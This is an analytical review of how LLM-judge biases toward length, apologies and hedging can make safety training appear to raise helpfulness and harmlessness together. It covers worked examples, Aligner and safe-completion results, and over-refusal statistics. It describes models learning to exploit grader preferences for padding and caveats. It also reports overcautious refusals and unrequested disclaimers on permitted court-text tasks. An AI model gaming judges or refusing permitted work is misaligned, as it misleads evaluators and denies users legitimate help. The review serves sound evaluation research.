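Advice is different because uncertainty can be part of the correct answer. Whether an adult can safely take ibuprofen depends on their health, so "probably" may be more accurate than "yes". The judges in PatientAgentBench had to look for appropriate uncertainty before giving full marks for safety. A judge that follows such a rubric should reward a justified hedge, even if it would mark one down in a quiz.

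Open-ended requests also leave the judge without a reference answer, and Ye and colleagues warn that without one, context easily sways separate scores. GPT-4o mini accepted nearly all hedged answers, but it might not do so for open-ended requests.

The little evidence on open-ended requests suggests that judges favor confident answers there too. In the MT-Bench experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, an assertive tone alone flipped between 25.5% and 42.5% of pairwise verdicts, depending on the judge. Giving this tone to all the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots raised them considerably in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts. But the experiment changed the tone of whole answers and did not test hedges separately, so a judge that favors an assertive tone might still not penalize an occasional "probably".

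On factual questions, the evidence suggests that judges don't reward hedging. A model that learned to hedge more would at best keep its score when a judge checks single answers against a reference, and it would lose when a judge compares its answers with equally correct ones that hedge less. None of these experiments asked a judge which answer was safer, so they don't show whether a harmlessness judge would reward the "probably" in the ibuprofen answer.

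## How judge bias could make safety training seem to improve both scores

Safety judges tend to reward apologies, judges of factual answers tend to mark down hedges, and the effect of length varies by judge. Biases like these could raise both scores only if three things happen.

For judge bias to raise both scores, safety training first has to change the length or wording of a model's answers, which it probably does. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in safety training from bare refusals towards answers that explain the refusal and suggest safer alternatives. Adding an explanation to "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" makes the answer longer. Second, a helpfulness judge has to reward one of these changes, such as the extra length. Third, a harmlessness judge has to reward another, such as an apology. Both win rates would then rise, even though the answers contained no more useful information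 and no less dangerous information than before.

Judge bias could still make both scores seem to improve, even though extra length did not make answers look safer, because the two judges can react to different features. But a feature that one judge rewards must not lower the other judge's score too much.

The features can occur in different answers. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, used one set of 900 prompts to grade helpfulness and another to grade harmlessness. In a test like this, a model could raise both scores by writing longer answers to the first set and apologising more in its answers to the second.

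### A worked example

Suppose safety training makes a model's answers longer and adds apologies but doesn't change their substance. An unbiased judge would give the answers from before and after training half of the wins each on both scales.

If AlpacaEval's formula had a length coefficient of 0.6 and the new answers were one standard deviation longer (both numbers are invented), the length term would be 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46 in log-odds. The logistic function converts this to a helpfulness win rate of 61% from length alone.

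The harmlessness figure's rise from 50% to 63% is based on Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment, where an apology raised win rates by 13 points when GPT-4o was the judge.

Suppose that the training also makes the model hedge, and that this lowers its log-odds of winning with the helpfulness judge by 0.30. That number is also invented, but it is modest. When Lee and colleagues hedged all of GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell by the equivalent of about 1.6 in log-odds. The table assumes that hedges don't affect the harmlessness judge.

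| Helpfulness judge | New answers | Sum | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards length | Longer, with apologies | 0.46 | 61% | 63% |
| Rewards length | Longer, with apologies and hedges | 0.16 | 54% | 63% |
| Indifferent to length | Longer, with apologies | 0 | 50% | 63% |
| Indifferent to length | Longer, with apologies and hedges | −0.30 | 43% | 63% |

The first row looks like a clear joint gain. The second also shows a joint gain, but a test would need about 600 comparisons to distinguish 54% from 50% with any confidence. In the last row, the same training appears to make the model safer but less helpful, so judge bias can also create an apparent alignment tax.

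These effects come from different kinds of test and may not combine this simply. AlpacaEval's length effect concerns general quality on ordinary instructions, while the apology effect comes from risky requests and from apologies that contradict the rest of the answer. If an answer were both long and apologetic, the apology might lower its helpfulness score. Pasch found that an ethical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 4.9 percentage points with GPT-4o, and the same drop here would cut the 61% to about 56%. With the 2026 judges that penalise padding, it might fall below 50%.

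### Training on a judge's verdicts

In the example, the new wording is a side effect of safety training. Developers can also cause it more directly by training a model on the verdicts of an LLM judge or a reward model, which can start the feedback loop that Pasch warns about.

OpenAI's safe-completion training shows how this could happen, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Instead of teaching a model only when to refuse, it teaches the model to help as far as the safety rules allow. During reinforcement learning, a reward model gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

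r = h × s

An answer can earn helpfulness points directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering relevant alternatives or giving good reasons for a refusal. In an invented example, full instructions for a dangerous request score *h* = 1 for helpfulness but *s* = 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, while a refusal with an explanation and three alternatives, with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to write the longest of the acceptable answers.

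This is sensible if the explanation and alternatives are useful. But if the reward model scores them too highly, the trained model will include them too often, and a test that uses a similar grader won't detect the mistake.

### What grading prompts ask for

The instructions that researchers give their judges differ widely, and some make these biases more likely to matter.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, used separate judges and prompts for harmlessness and helpfulness, and neither prompt mentions length. GPT-4 graded harmlessness, checking for things like prejudice, insults and breaches of privacy. GPT-3.5 graded helpfulness, because OpenAI's content policy did not allow GPT-4 to grade the helpfulness of answers to such requests.

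Using separate prompts to score helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't guarantee that the two scores are independent. In one of the published examples, a user wants to beat up a classmate who is running against them for class president. One answer only advises a better election strategy. The other, which is longer, suggests a private talk or a compromise and warns of serious consequences. GPT-3.5 gave them 3 and 7 for helpfulness, citing both the suggestions and the warning in the longer answer's favor. The suggestions alone justify a higher score, but the warning may also have raised it, and a harmlessness judge would probably reward the warning too.

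Both prompts also include an instruction to avoid equal scores. In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) similarly told GPT-4 to find a difference between two answers whenever it could. If the answers have the same substance, a judge that avoids ties has little except wording to base its choice on.

Some judge prompts encourage long answers and others discourage them. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) lists "Depth of Explanation" among the criteria in its helpfulness prompt. Lou and colleagues instead told their helpfulness judge to watch for verbosity, but their harmlessness prompt does not mention length. The prompt in *PopAlign* (2024), which asks for an overall verdict, defines a good answer as helpful, relevant and concise. The same padding could therefore raise a model's score in one study and lower it in another. Telling judges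 to ignore length may not solve the problem, since the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were given that instruction and still reacted to padding.

Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for both scores in a single prompt, and told it that the two qualities are independent and that helpful answers are concise. They also gave it a "standard answer" for comparison, which GPT-4o itself had written under instructions to decline harmful requests politely and offer constructive guidance where possible. A model that learns to refuse in this style will write answers that resemble the standard ones, which might raise both of its scores.

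Other researchers ask the judge for only one overall score. In *GuardAlign* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, GPT-4 Turbo rated harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail together on a scale from 1 to 10. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a similar prompt for text. A single score cannot show that harmlessness and helpfulness both improved, because a large gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Since detail counts toward the score, a longer answer can also score higher even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

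How researchers summarise the verdicts also matters. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average win–tie rate of more than 66% for its method, with GPT-4 as judge. This measure counts ties as successes, so if two equally good methods tie in 32% of comparisons and split the rest, each has a win–tie rate of 66% (34 + 32). Readers need separate win and loss rates to tell how much better a method was.

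### Aligner's gains in 2024

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported gains on both scores for 11 chatbots. Aligner is a small model that rewrites other models' answers. It learned from answers that GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators had corrected to be more helpful, harmless and honest.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner raised helpfulness by 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8% on average across two sets of safety-related questions. The paper's abstract reports a much larger helpfulness gain, 68.9%, alongside a harmlessness gain. These two gains seem to come from different questions, because 68.9% matches the average of two other tests, which covered empathy and dialogue.

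These percentages are probably the share of wins minus the share of losses. Lou and colleagues use that formula in their follow-up work, which lists Aligner's results next to their own. With no ties, the win rates of 61% and 63% in the worked example would be gains of 22% and 26%. Wording effects of that size could produce average gains like Aligner's without any improvement in substance, though this doesn't show that they did.

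The main results table doesn't include answer lengths or human verdicts that would help settle the matter, and the grading procedure is described in an appendix, not the main text. The judge was probably a GPT model, since Liang and colleagues cite *Aligner* as a source for their GPT-4o prompts. If it was GPT-4, it may have favoured rewritten answers because it helped write the corrections Aligner was trained on.

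One result does control for length. A smaller version of Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%. Length is unlikely to explain that gain, but the gain is small, and AlpacaEval does not measure harmlessness.

Other results suggest that rewriting did not raise both scores automatically. On one of the two question sets, the 7-billion-parameter Aligner made three of the 11 chatbots less helpful. Ji and colleagues also tested self-critique, in which a chatbot criticises and revises its own answer. For a chatbot called Beaver-7B, this raised helpfulness by 12.8% but lowered harmlessness by 11.6%. If the judge had favoured answers just because they were revised, it should have preferred Beaver-7B's revised answers on both scales.

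### How the scores changed as answers grew

*Stream Aligner* provides some evidence about length itself. Its method works like Aligner but corrects one sentence at a time, so the answer grows with each round of correction. The table shows the net gains, in per cent, when a small version corrected Llama 2 70B's answers.

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | −29.2 |
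| 3 | 76.1 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 62.7 | −13.0 |
| 7 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 22.2 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, which are the results after seven rounds. If the researchers had stopped after five rounds, they would have found a trade-off. After ten rounds, most of the helpfulness gain was gone.

Lou and colleagues think that helpfulness fell because the answers became too wordy, and that harmlessness rose because the added text was generally safe. Their prompts fit this explanation, since they told only the helpfulness judge to watch for verbosity. A prompt that rewarded depth might have produced a larger combined gain in the two scores from the same answers.

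The harmlessness scores vary a lot from round to round, which the researchers attribute to unstable evaluation. Each new sentence also added content, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. In one training example, a sentence that declined to give advice on violence became one urging the user to seek professional help, which is more cautious in tone but also more useful. GPT-4 was again the judge, and it was also one of three models that wrote the training corrections.

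### OpenAI's safe-completion results

Judge bias is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's results. Yuan and colleagues compared a model trained to refuse with an otherwise identical model trained to give safe completions. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. A reasoning model marked each answer as safe or unsafe and graded its helpfulness from 1 to 4.

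With safe-completion training, the model gave safer answers to "dual-use" requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Its safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests, and its helpfulness rose substantially. Human reviewers also evaluated the models, and the paper describes the findings as consistent across both kinds of grader.

One of the paper's examples shows a real change in content. When a user asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance, o3 gave specific values. GPT-5 apologised, declined to give them, and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. The apology and longer refusal might raise GPT-5's score with some judges, but a judge that ignored wording should also rate its answer as safer.

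The helpfulness gain is harder to interpret, partly because Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, to avoid giving credit for dangerous help. In an invented example, a refusal-trained model receives ten dual-use requests. It answers five in full, which is unsafe but earns a helpfulness grade of 4 each time, and refuses the other five, which is safe but earns a 1. A second model gives safe partial answers to all ten and earns 2.5 each time.

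| Model | Average over all answers | Average over safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Safe completions | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two models are equally helpful overall, but the second looks far more helpful when only safe answers are counted. It is the better model, because it gives the same help without the danger. Still, part of a reported rise in helpfulness could come from excluding the older model's most detailed answers.

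Even when the two models are matched, a grader that overrates explanations and alternatives would favour the new one, because its training is meant to produce them in place of short refusals. The human reviews are the best evidence that the gain isn't due only to judge bias, although people may also like a polite explanation that gives them little practical help.

### Where people and GPT-4o disagreed

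Liang and colleagues' results show how much the choice of grader can matter. They trained models with several methods that aim to improve both qualities. Student volunteers ranked the answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o also graded the answers and estimated how strongly each model refused 817 ordinary questions. The table gives GPT-4o's grades and refusal estimates for the models based on Llama 3.1 8B. The human results are not broken down by base model.

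| Method | Refusal score | Helpfulness grade from GPT-4o (1–10) | Helpfulness win rate with people | Harmlessness win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Vector (Liang and colleagues' own method) | 0.101 | 6.09 | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.212 | 5.94 | 31.8% | 55.0% |
| Reward Soup | 0.189 | 5.81 | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| BFPO | 0.065 | 5.42 | 52.3% | 34.1% |

People and GPT-4o agreed that Liang and colleagues' own method was the most helpful, but they disagreed about the other three. GPT-4o found Safe-RLHF and Reward Soup, the two methods with the most refusals, more helpful than BFPO, while people found BFPO more helpful than either. GPT-4o also graded Safe-RLHF higher than BFPO on harmlessness (8.44 against 5.94), so a developer who used it as the judge and switched from BFPO to Safe-RLHF would see both scores rise. With people as judges, harmlessness would rise but helpfulness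 would fall.

This is the pattern we would expect from judge bias. But the sample was small, with ten sets of ten questions, and GPT-4o ranked the methods differently depending on the base model. With Mistral 7B, for example, it rated BFPO well above Safe-RLHF for helpfulness.

Liang and colleagues also describe individual answers on which GPT-4o and people disagreed. One model, asked how to make an ex-partner regret a break-up, replied that trying to do so was unethical and illegal and could lead to criminal charges, then recommended healing and counselling. GPT-4o approved of this answer, but people did not. GPT-4o also accepted the single word "Auckland" as the answer to a question about a city, which people found too short. In these examples, GPT-4o tolerated needless warnings more than people did, but it did not simply prefer long answers.

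### Joint training without a joint gain

A model can score well on both safety and helpfulness. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, the March 2026 study in which the two scores moved in opposite directions, GPT-5.1 scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on safety (2.51 against 1.39, on a scale from 0 to 3) and on helpfulness (2.60 against 2.25). But training four smaller models on both qualities at once did not clearly improve both scores.

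The study took precautions that many chatbot comparisons lack. Its 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which agents work with simulated software. The benchmark's original helpfulness prompt essentially had the judge rate whether the agent had completed the task safely, so an agent could earn a higher helpfulness score just by being safer. The researcher, Benjamin Plaut, removed everything about safety from the prompt. Plaut also used two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, and had each one grade the models trained on the other's verdicts. This makes it harder for a model to score well by learning one judge's biases.

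One task asked an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, the agent guessed a dose and changed the record, which earned 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After training, it asked the user to confirm the dose, which earned 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The agent's behaviour really changed and became less convenient for the user, so caution did not raise both scores here.

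The lack of a joint gain may have other causes. Plaut tested only one training method and one benchmark, and had much less training data for the combined goal than for either goal alone.

The claim that judge bias contributes to the joint gains developers report is still an inference. The experiments on apologies, hedges and padding changed wording but did not train a model for safety, while the training studies changed wording and substance together. *Stream Aligner* comes closest to connecting judge bias with the joint gains, but it cannot show how much of each gain would remain if the answers had the same length and no added caution.

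### Separating wording from substance

The most direct check is to delete the caveats and have the judge grade the answers again. In the worked example, removing the apologies would lower the harmlessness win rate from 63% back to 50%. If it fell only to 60%, most of the gain would come from something else. Researchers could also add the same apologies to the older model's answers, which should cancel the advantage if the apologies caused it. They would need to treat useful warnings separately, because deleting a warning about stomach ulcers from advice on ibuprofen makes the answer worse.

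Researchers should apply the same length control to both scores or compare answers of similar length. For risky requests, they should analyse refusals separately. A refusal is often both the shortest and the safest answer, so a regression could make brevity look beneficial when the benefit comes from refusing.

Scoring the answers with a different judge can reveal biases that the first judge shares with the training process, as in Plaut's study. But the new judge must have different biases, so replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo would not have helped in the apology experiment.

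People should also grade a sample of the answers, rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately without knowing which model wrote each answer. The grading instructions should not give credit for disclaimers alone. Having people grade the edited answers too would show whether the wording also affects their ratings.

Finally, developers should report how often a model adds disclaimers separately from how often it refuses. Liang and colleagues' refusal score mixes the two because their prompt lists disclaimers as a possible sign of refusal. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (June 2026) counts refusals and unrequested warnings separately. It tested five models on summarising or translating passages from Swiss court rulings, mostly about sexual offences, and classified each response by a majority vote of three LLM judges.

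| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Disclaimer on summary | Disclaimer on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

The researchers ran every prompt three times because the same model could refuse a request once and accept it the next time. Gemma almost never refused but added a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations. If only refusals were counted, Gemma would look nearly identical to Qwen, which added no disclaimers.
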